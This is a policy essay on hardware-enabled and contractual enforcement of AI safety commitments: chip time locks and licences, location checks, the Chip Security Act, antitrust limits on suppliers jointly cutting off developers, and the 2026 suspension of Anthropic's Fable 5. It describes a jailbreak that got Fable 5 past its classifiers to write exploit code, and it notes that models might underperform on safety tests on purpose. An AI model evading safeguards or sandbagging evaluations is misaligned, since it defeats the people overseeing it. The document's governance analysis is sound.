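Petrie and colleagues use the term *binding commitment* for a ruleset that the chip's owner accepts voluntarily and can't remove until a set date. For this, the processor needs a reliable clock and a private key to sign a statement of the ruleset and the end date. A rival would check the signature against a list of genuine chips. The second report, Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggests that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them.

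### Two developers lock their clusters

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have 500,000 chips with this mechanism. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but runs at 40% of that speed. On 1 January, both lock all their chips until 30 June to a rule that no model may be trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Without the lock, either could reach that limit in about 58 days.

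The cap needs two supporting rules. The chips must reject weights that have no receipt, or a developer could train a model elsewhere and then continue training it on these chips. They must also encrypt large models so that only other locked chips can run them, or a developer could train up to the cap and then finish training on ordinary machines.

Both developers also promise to renew the lock by 1 May. If B misses that date, A has two months' warning, during which neither can use its locked chips to pass the cap. A can use the time to prepare its own training run, negotiate or alert a regulator. Without the warning, B could train a model to just below the cap by 30 June and pass the cap minutes after the lock ended.

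One party has to renew first, though. If A locked all its chips until the end of December and B then declined, A's chips would stay locked for six months while B trained whatever it liked. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns locking part of their hardware. A might renew the lock on 50,000 chips, check that B had done the same, and continue for ten rounds. If B stopped at any point, A would have locked at most 50,000 more chips than B, a tenth of its cluster.

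Neither developer needs a supplier to enforce the cap during the six months. But either can leave when the lock ends, so the arrangement continues after that only if both want it to.

### Licences that a chip needs to keep working

A regulator or chip maker might want to stop a developer that hasn't locked itself into any commitment. Petrie and colleagues propose an operating licence, a digital permission that the chip needs to keep working and that expires unless the regulator or chip maker renews it. Withholding renewal is more reliable than sending a "stop" signal, which the owner could block because it controls what reaches the chip.

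A licence could cover a fixed period or a fixed number of operations, as Scher and Thiergart note, and renewal could depend on the chips reporting their location or activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Developer A's 500,000 chips would then do the work of 5,000, and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take almost 16 years. Intel has already sold licences that unlock features of its processors.

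A cloud provider can cut off a developer sooner than an expiring chip licence would. If a chip renews a 30-day licence the day before its owner breaks a promise, it will keep working for another 29 days. The average wait would be about 15 days, or three to four days with weekly licences, but more frequent renewals would increase the chance that a fault in the licensing system stops an honest developer. Licences would be most useful for chips that a developer owns or leases, because no outside cloud provider can switch those off.

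If nobody acts, a developer is free to train when its lock expires but has to stop when its licence expires. Licences could therefore restrain a developer even when its supplier would rather do nothing, but only if they don't renew automatically. An authority licensing millions of chips would probably automate renewals, and somebody would then have to decide to stop renewing a very large customer's licences.

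### Which promises a chip could enforce

| Commitment | Could a rule in the chip enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Keep training below a compute cap | Yes, if the chips can count reliably across the whole cluster |
| Pause large training runs | Mostly, by limiting how many chips can work together |
| Keep model weights on approved machines | Yes, by encrypting them for those machines only |
| Stop training if a test score is too high | Partly, because a model might score low on purpose |
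| Release a model only if it is safe | No, because nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough |
| Prevent harmful use | Rarely, because the harm may depend on what someone does with the answer |
| Report incidents or admit an evaluator | No, because these things happen outside the chip |

In the opening example, the chips could run an automated test at regular intervals during training and block further training once the model's score passed the biological threshold. But developers could train a model to underperform on such tests, a problem that Petrie and colleagues consider very difficult and unsolved. The chips also can't conduct a laboratory trial, so they would have to rely on the quick tests that Anthropic found inconclusive.

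A licence could cover vaguer promises. For instance, an authority might renew a developer's licence only after an audit of its safety tests. This again raises the questions of who audits the developer and who declares a breach, because the chip would only enforce the authority's decision.

David Dalrymple, who first proposed flexHEGs, imagined chips that would check every rule themselves, without telling any authority who owned them or what they were doing. In their 2025 report, he and his co-authors concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. They now treat automatic enforcement as one option. Another option they discuss is to use the chips only to verify what a developer has done and let people decide how to respond.

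### Chips without the mechanism

The owner of a locked chip can still use a different chip. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even a ruleset agreed between governments couldn't bind everyone permanently, because a country that makes chips could go back to making ordinary ones. Most developers can't make chips, but they can buy or rent them. Google designs its own chips and could leave the mechanism out.

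In the example above, B could reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations within six months on about 160,000 ordinary chips. It would have to hide a very large data centre to keep this secret, but could rent one if it didn't mind being caught. The lock therefore works best against a developer that wants to appear to keep its promise. To stop an openly defiant developer, suppliers would still have to refuse to sell or rent it ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose registering chips and monitoring the factories that make them, with intelligence agencies looking for undeclared stockpiles.

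Replacing ordinary chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the mechanism to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers started work in January 2027, the replacement would be complete between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Ansari cites a slower estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread.

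A simple calculation gives a similar result for the replacement period. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the mechanism, chips without it would fall to 40% of total compute after one year and about 6% after three. If growth slowed, replacement would take longer.

But a small share can still be a lot of chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic alone had more than seven times the compute a developer would need to break the cap in the example. Old chips would stop mattering much sooner under a cap that rose with the frontier than under a fixed one. A fixed cap would probably need a register of old chips or an agreement to retire them.

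Existing chips could get a weaker version sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card that connects a group of chips to the rest of the cluster, since much of the data passes through it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding licences through a firmware update, which might take less than a year on chips with common security features. Scher and Thiergart think such an update is very unlikely to withstand a government trying to bypass it, although security cameras and inspections could help. A company would find it harder than a government to keep cheating secret, because its data centre would be full of its own employees and contractors.

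### What the enclosure has to withstand

What the enclosure has to do depends on the promise. If a developer wants to prove what it did last month, a *tamper-evident* enclosure may be enough. It lets an inspector see that somebody has interfered with it, so a developer can't secretly alter many chips. It doesn't protect a promise about the future, because a developer that no longer cared about being caught could open the enclosure and carry on training.

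A time lock therefore needs a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before anyone can remove the rule. The enclosure must work even if the owner has cut the power, and it must almost never disable a chip by mistake. It also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. Petrie and Aarne found two companies, IBM and Private Machines, selling devices with the highest American security rating for such protection, but both make them for encryption hardware, not AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

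Ansari argues that the protection can be imperfect as long as cheating costs companies more than complying and governments can't cheat without leaving evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that breaking a promise is worth $2 billion to a developer, which has to defeat 160,000 chips one by one. If each chip cost more than $12,500 to defeat, the developer would lose money even if nobody noticed. This reasoning fails if a single flaw lets someone defeat every chip at once, which is one reason to have outsiders examine the design.

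Someone could also compromise the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and if 160,000 were, it would almost certainly include one. The inspectors would still have to recognise that the device had been compromised.

### What chip makers and Congress are doing now

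Parts of the mechanism already exist. Many AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and some can use confidential computing to prove their identity and configuration. But Nvidia's early version of confidential computing covered only one server, according to Petrie and Aarne, while a frontier training run uses thousands. They also mention a prototype that monitors a chip's work through its power use. In April 2026, Ansari still classed tamper-resistant operation counters, hardware-enforced licences and built-in off-switches as needing further research and development.

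Companies are much closer to checking where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software for this kind of check (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

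Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't enforce a limit. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that reads data from the servers without changing anything and sends the data to Nvidia. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia may not need a formal penalty, because cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia appears willing to use its commercial power to make customers accept monitoring, at least when Congress is pressing it to prevent chip smuggling.

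The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Chip makers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, would also have the department study further safeguards (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

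The Senate then included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

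The Act wouldn't make any developer keep a safety promise, because its tracking rules apply to chips sent abroad and reveal where a chip is, not what it is computing. But a reliable way of identifying each chip would also help with locks and licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location checks could eventually support agreements to reserve advanced chips for developers that meet responsible standards.

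### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, quotes this slogan and agrees with it in *The Chip Security Act*, its piece on the legislation of that name. The group says the legislation explicitly forbids kill switches, which are functions that let someone disable a chip remotely.

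The clause it quotes is weaker than that, and only bars interpreting the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If the final version keeps this wording, the Commerce Department couldn't use the Act to demand a kill switch, or presumably a training cap. But Nvidia could still build one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

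Critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Action Fund replies that location software can't read a customer's data or slow a chip down. This is a good defence of location checks, but not of a chip that enforces a training cap, because that chip has to measure the customer's work and sometimes block it. Petrie and colleagues themselves say that a licence required for general use would effectively be a remote off-switch. Both Nvidia and the Act's supporters have rejected the kind of control such a licence would need.

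The security objection to that control is serious. A thief who stole the licensing keys could issue licences to anyone, and an attack that shut down the licensing system could eventually stop every chip that depended on it, including those running hospitals' software. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips fall back on a basic ruleset that always permits small clusters and approved models. Hospitals could then keep using those models, but if the basic ruleset contained a mistake, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

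A voluntary time lock is less dangerous, because no outsider has to keep approving the chip's work. In the flexHEG design, the mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering would also be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Nvidia might still object to any circuit that can block a customer's work, since a flaw in it could be very expensive.

### Who holds the keys

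The lock would be useless if a developer could loosen its own ruleset before the end date, so someone else would have to hold the key. Nvidia could do it, since it already signs the firmware for its chips, but it might favour a large customer. A regulator holding the key might act for political reasons.

For a promise between American developers, an independent trustee and a regulator could each hold part of the key. The developer could tighten its ruleset alone, but would need both of their signatures to loosen it early. They could both sign if a faulty rule stopped harmless work. This would be a waiver like the one in the sample contract, except that the developer would have to persuade two bodies that earn nothing from its business.

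Splitting the key isn't enough if the chips also need regular updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless it installed a security update every three months. Whoever signed the updates could then shut down the chips by withholding a signature, even if the developer had agreed only to a training cap. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to protect owners' privacy is probably to do without forced updates. Some owners would then leave known security flaws unrepaired.

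Foreign buyers have more to fear, because if American companies or officials held the keys, the US government could threaten to stop data centres in other countries. Ansari expects many governments to find this unacceptable. He contrasts this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with the host governments' consent and can't switch them off remotely.

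Petrie and colleagues reply that each licence or rule could require approval from a majority of a group of governments, so that no single country could misuse it. Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, which might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. The device would stop if the processors disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly relax a rule, but either could stop the chips by making its processor disagree.

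## Joint action by suppliers and competition law

If one cloud provider suspends a developer, the developer can resume its training run at another. Suppliers may therefore have to act together to stop a breach, but an agreement among companies to refuse a customer may violate competition law.

### A game between two suppliers

Suppose a developer that has broken its promise rents compute from two suppliers, each of which makes $1 billion in profit from the arrangement. If only one supplier refuses to serve the developer, the other takes over that supplier's work and profit. If both refuse, the training run stops. Suppose stopping the run is worth $1.5 billion to each supplier, because each expects a serious accident to damage the whole industry. The table shows each supplier's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with both continuing to serve the developer. The first supplier's figure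 comes first.

| | Second supplier refuses | Second supplier continues |
|---|---|---|
| First supplier refuses | +0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| First supplier continues | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each of the two suppliers earns more by continuing to supply, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue, although they would be better off if both refused.

Now suppose a supplier must pay a penalty if it keeps serving the developer after a declared breach. If the penalty is above $1 billion, each supplier refuses service regardless of what the other does. If it is between $500 million and $1 billion, each refuses only if it expects the other to refuse too.

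The suppliers might accept such a penalty voluntarily if it took effect only once both had signed. Signing first would then be safe, because a supplier would gain $500 million if the other signed and lose nothing if it didn't. The pledge in Han and colleagues' model of racing developers works the same way.

The result depends on how much suppliers care about stopping the run. If each valued stopping it at only $800 million, both would prefer to continue, and neither would sign. Such low valuations may be usual, since most of the benefit goes to the public. A shortage of compute makes cooperation easier. If a supplier could quickly rent the machines elsewhere and lose only $200 million by refusing, joint refusal would be worth $1.3 billion to each. That is more than either could gain by taking the other's business, so each would refuse if it trusted the other to refuse too. A third supplier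 with enough spare machines could still undo the arrangement.

### Which agreements the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it doesn't cover a company acting alone. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company can generally choose its own customers.

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing among rivals, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In October 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight analysed "pacing agreements", in which developers would jointly slow down AI development. It concluded that the choice of standard would decide whether such an agreement was lawful.

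| Who agrees | Likely standard | Leading cases |
|---|---|---|
| One developer and its supplier | Rule of reason | *NYNEX v. Discon*, *Leegin* |
| Rival developers, to slow down or cap training | Illegal per se if the court sees only a limit on output, otherwise rule of reason | *Socony-Vacuum*, *Professional Engineers* |
| Suppliers, to refuse a developer | Illegal per se if they control something the developer needs and have no plausible efficiency reason, otherwise rule of reason | *Klor's*, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* |
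| One supplier and several rival developers, separately | Rule of reason, unless the developers have in effect agreed with one another | *Interstate Circuit*, *Toys "R" Us* |

A clause agreed between one developer and its supplier, like the earlier sample, carries the least antitrust risk. In *NYNEX* (1998) the Supreme Court held that the strict rule against boycotts applies only when direct competitors agree with each other. Someone challenging the sample clause would have to show that it harmed competition in a whole market, which is difficult if the developer's rivals can keep training.

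An agreement among developers is much riskier. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat coordinated slowing as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would probably not justify an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production. Agreeing to invest jointly in safety research, with each developer setting its own timetable, is safer than agreeing to slow down together. Promises to test models or protect their weights should also be safer than a promise to pause, because they restrict output less.

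Joint action carries a real risk of a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated pacing of AI development, and executives at competing developers publicly supported him. Six days later a group of subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety but object to companies arranging this privately. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement.

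### When suppliers refuse together

Lawyers call a joint refusal to deal a *group boycott*. In *Klor's* (1959), a small appliance shop claimed that manufacturers and distributors had agreed with a larger store next door not to sell to the shop on fair terms. The Supreme Court allowed the claim even though customers could buy appliances at many other shops. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court limited this strict rule mainly to groups that control something the target needs to compete. Large cloud providers could jointly stop a developer's training, but they would therefore be much more likely to face the strict rule than two small providers, whose refusal would carry little legal risk but have little effect.

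The closest precedent to a private enforcement scheme is probably *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers agreed not to supply any shop that sold cheap copies of their designs. Their guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules. The guild argued that copying was wrong and that it was protecting its members. The Supreme Court said that even if copying had been unlawful in every state, the designers could not combine to police it themselves. Cloud providers that set up a joint tribunal to judge developers would be doing something similar, although a developer's consent in advance would distinguish their scheme from the guild's.

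A single supplier can also break competition law by collecting the same promise from several companies that compete with each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors accepted the main demands, and the Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with one another. In *Toys "R" Us* (2000), an appeals court reached a similar conclusion about toy makers that had each agreed to limit sales to discount clubs on the understanding that the others would do the same.

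If Amazon offers every frontier developer the same suspension clause, and each has its own reasons to sign, the contracts are probably separate. But if Amazon tells OpenAI that Anthropic will sign only if OpenAI does, the contracts start to look like one agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Unfortunately, a developer's best reason to promise a pause is that its rivals will pause too. Publishing each contract would let developers see what their rivals have promised without the supplier passing messages between them, but it wouldn't stop a clause that takes effect only when a rival signs from looking like an agreement between the developers.

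The supplier must also be careful with the confidential information it holds about developers. Legal 500 compares two recent cases about casino hotels that used the same pricing software. One appeals court dismissed the claims in August 2025, and another revived similar claims in July 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) describes the US government's lawsuit against Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures from meat processors and sent them back in lightly anonymised reports. A cloud provider enforcing several developers' promises should therefore never show one developer another's training schedule or use of compute.

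### Safety as a defence

American courts have mostly rejected the argument that competition itself is unsafe. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, claiming that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition would be safer, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

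*Radiant Burners* (1961) resembles supplier enforcement. A gas industry association tested burners for safety and durability. One manufacturer sued, alleging that gas companies refused to supply gas to burners that failed, that the tests weren't objective, and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations were enough for the lawsuit to proceed. It didn't decide whether the burner was safe, so the case leaves open whether suppliers can act on a fair test. The case does show the risk of letting a developer's competitors help run the test.

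A later case, *Wilk*, left some room for the defence. The American Medical Association had discouraged doctors from working with chiropractors, and an appeals court let it argue that it was protecting patients. The association had to show that its concern was genuine and reasonable, and that it couldn't have protected patients in a way that restricted competition less. It lost, partly because it could have tried educating the public instead. A supplier that suspended a developer's account would face the same question of whether it could have done something less restrictive, such as stopping one training run or reporting the breach to a regulator.

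Experts still disagree about how this law applies to AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and count as *ancillary restraints*, which are limits that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers made their position worse by talking about slowing down, and that they should have proposed common safety protocols and treated any delay as a side effect. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both opinions.

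Lawrence is right that preventing a disaster could leave consumers with more and better AI in the long run. But to be ancillary, the limit must also be necessary to the joint project. Suppliers can run a shared testing laboratory without agreeing to boycott developers that fail its tests, so a court may decide that the boycott isn't ancillary. Eleven states and the District of Columbia want federal guidance to make this requirement explicit, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

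The possible damages are large enough to deter suppliers even if they expect to win. A successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses. If two suppliers suspended a developer together, and a court found this illegal and put the developer's losses at $10 billion, they would owe $30 billion, or $15 billion each if they split it equally. In the game above, joint refusal made each supplier only $500 million better off, so the expected damages would exceed the gain if the chance of losing were above about 3.3%.

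Holland & Knight say the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. It makes courts judge joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government in time, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. Under that limit, with the same figures, each supplier would owe $5 billion, and the gain would disappear only if the chance of losing exceeded 10%.

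A joint laboratory for testing models could qualify for this protection, but a joint refusal to supply probably couldn't, because it is neither research nor production. The Act also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a shared pause would. It gives similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, but not to participating companies.

### Exemptions and official guidance

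Amodei wants the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want to protect themselves from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

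The Justice Department has been more open to issuing guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said in September that it was considering updating its cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. No developer had asked him for a meeting at that point. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

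The existing guidelines, from 2014, cover companies that share technical information about cyber threats. They would be a good model for developers and suppliers that want to warn each other about a dangerous model. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the guidelines don't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. They presumably don't cover a joint suspension either. Agency guidance may persuade a judge, but it can't stop a private lawsuit.

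Little broader advice is available. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. When the comment period closed in May, the agencies had not issued replacement guidelines, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption was still only a proposal in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of unnamed competition experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One expert worried about the "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

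Congress has granted a narrow exemption before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the act expires on 11 December 2026 and that the House version of the defence bill would extend it until 2035. An exemption for suppliers would have to go further and cover a refusal to sell as well as an exchange of information.

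### The European position

EU law also bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. Mayer Brown notes that looser coordination is enough, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove a formal agreement. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. This gives suppliers a clearer way to justify an agreement on safety grounds than American law does, but they have to prove that it meets each condition.

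A shared standard can also be too low. The Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes more than the law required, Clubic reports. Developers and suppliers that agree on safety rules should therefore leave everyone free to exceed them.

EU competition law restricts dominant companies even when they act alone. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns defended its restrictions on supply partly by claiming that competitors' nails were dangerous. The court replied that a dominant company shouldn't act on its own initiative to remove products it considered dangerous, because public authorities existed to do that. A dominant supplier in Europe would face much less legal risk acting on a regulator's finding than on its own.

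### When the supplier is also a rival

Google supplies Anthropic with compute and competes with it. If Google suspended Anthropic on its own, Section 2 of the Sherman Act would apply only if Google had a monopoly or was dangerously close to one. No cloud provider seems close to a monopoly in AI compute, since the five largest owners together own 71% of it.

Even a monopolist can usually refuse to help a competitor. *Aspen Skiing* (1985) was an exception. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company because it had given up profitable sales, apparently to hurt its rival. The Court later described the case as close to the limit of antitrust liability. SpaceX could therefore probably use its 90-day exit from its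 contract with Anthropic without violating federal antitrust law, even if it wanted the chips for Grok, so Anthropic's best protection is the contract itself.

The law may become stricter, as Legal 500 reports that California has passed its own ban on monopolisation, which the state can enforce from 2027. Even under current law, the risk is much greater if Google and Amazon agree to suspend Anthropic together than if either acts alone, because both compete with Anthropic and a court could treat the joint suspension as a boycott.

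A supplier can reduce the suspicion by following neutral rules. It should apply the same clause to every frontier customer, and to its own AI laboratory if it has one. An outside panel should decide whether a breach occurred. The staff who carry out the suspension shouldn't work for the team that sells the supplier's models, or share any customer information with that team. The supplier shouldn't use the freed machines for its own models during the suspension. If Google suspended Anthropic and used the freed chips for Gemini, a jury might not believe it had acted for safety.

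### Lawful ways to bind every supplier

Legislation gives suppliers the strongest protection. If a federal law orders every supplier to suspend a developer after an official finding, the suppliers are obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. They can also lobby for the law together, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that antitrust law doesn't prevent companies from jointly asking for legislation.

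Anthropic has pitched a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the normal rules for court orders, a supplier that knew about the order and helped the developer defy it could be in contempt. A bill could make this clearer by naming the suppliers. But an ordinary broken promise wouldn't pose a risk that serious, and a new law could take years to pass.

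A government-supervised agreement might be quicker. The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when there is a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that the same purpose couldn't reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. It could sponsor an agreement in which the cloud providers promise to carry out a panel's suspension orders. The main obstacle is political, since the administration would have to want such an agreement.

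Informal encouragement from officials doesn't give companies immunity from competition law. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) said that government employees had known about their scheme and approved of it, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. If signatories of the White House Accord agreed to cut off a developer, the Accord wouldn't protect them either, because it didn't go through the statutory process.

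Suppliers could sign identical but independent contracts without any new law. Anthropic could ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft to accept the same suspension clause, negotiating with each separately. The suppliers would promise nothing to one another, and after a breach the panel would send its order to each of them. Anthropic could ask the Justice Department in advance for a business review letter saying whether it would challenge the plan, though the letter wouldn't bind states or private plaintiffs. Consumers might still claim that the suppliers had secretly coordinated, but similar contracts alone don't prove that.

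No supplier's duty should depend on what the others do, so that the contracts stay independent. Each supplier then needs a reason to refuse service even if it expects the others to keep supplying the developer. In the game, this required a penalty above $1 billion. Since a court might not enforce a penalty that large, it would be better to make refusing less expensive, as clause 7 of the sample contract does.

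## What happened when suppliers cut customers off

No supplier is publicly known to have withdrawn compute from a frontier developer over a broken safety promise. But suppliers have cut off other customers, and in 2026 the US government twice tried to cut Anthropic off from people the company did business with. These cases show that a cut-off can happen quickly and may require little evidence.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

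On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small group of organisations that defend important systems. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including *classifiers* (smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking). Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way to prompt a model to get past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

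Amazon told Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, mostly from unnamed sources.

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak. At least five other companies also call that evening or the next morning |
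| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written export-control order that takes effect at once |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

The 90-minute deadline applied to the phone call, and Anthropic let it pass. After a morning of requests, it still had not disabled the models. It did so only after a letter made this a legal duty, and then in under five hours. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes the letter's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

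The order required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, though the order didn't require that. Its older models stayed online.

The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains why this was legally doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule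 concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but this order also covered Canadians and Britons.

### Whether the alarm was justified

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the letter gave no specific reason. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It warned that if the government treated every developer this way, nobody could release a new frontier model.

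Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including one of its small, older ones. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It said the jailbreak had only gotten requests within that margin past the classifiers.

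The government gave more than one explanation. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the administration then acted "reluctantly". The letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed, referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic said officials never raised this with the company.

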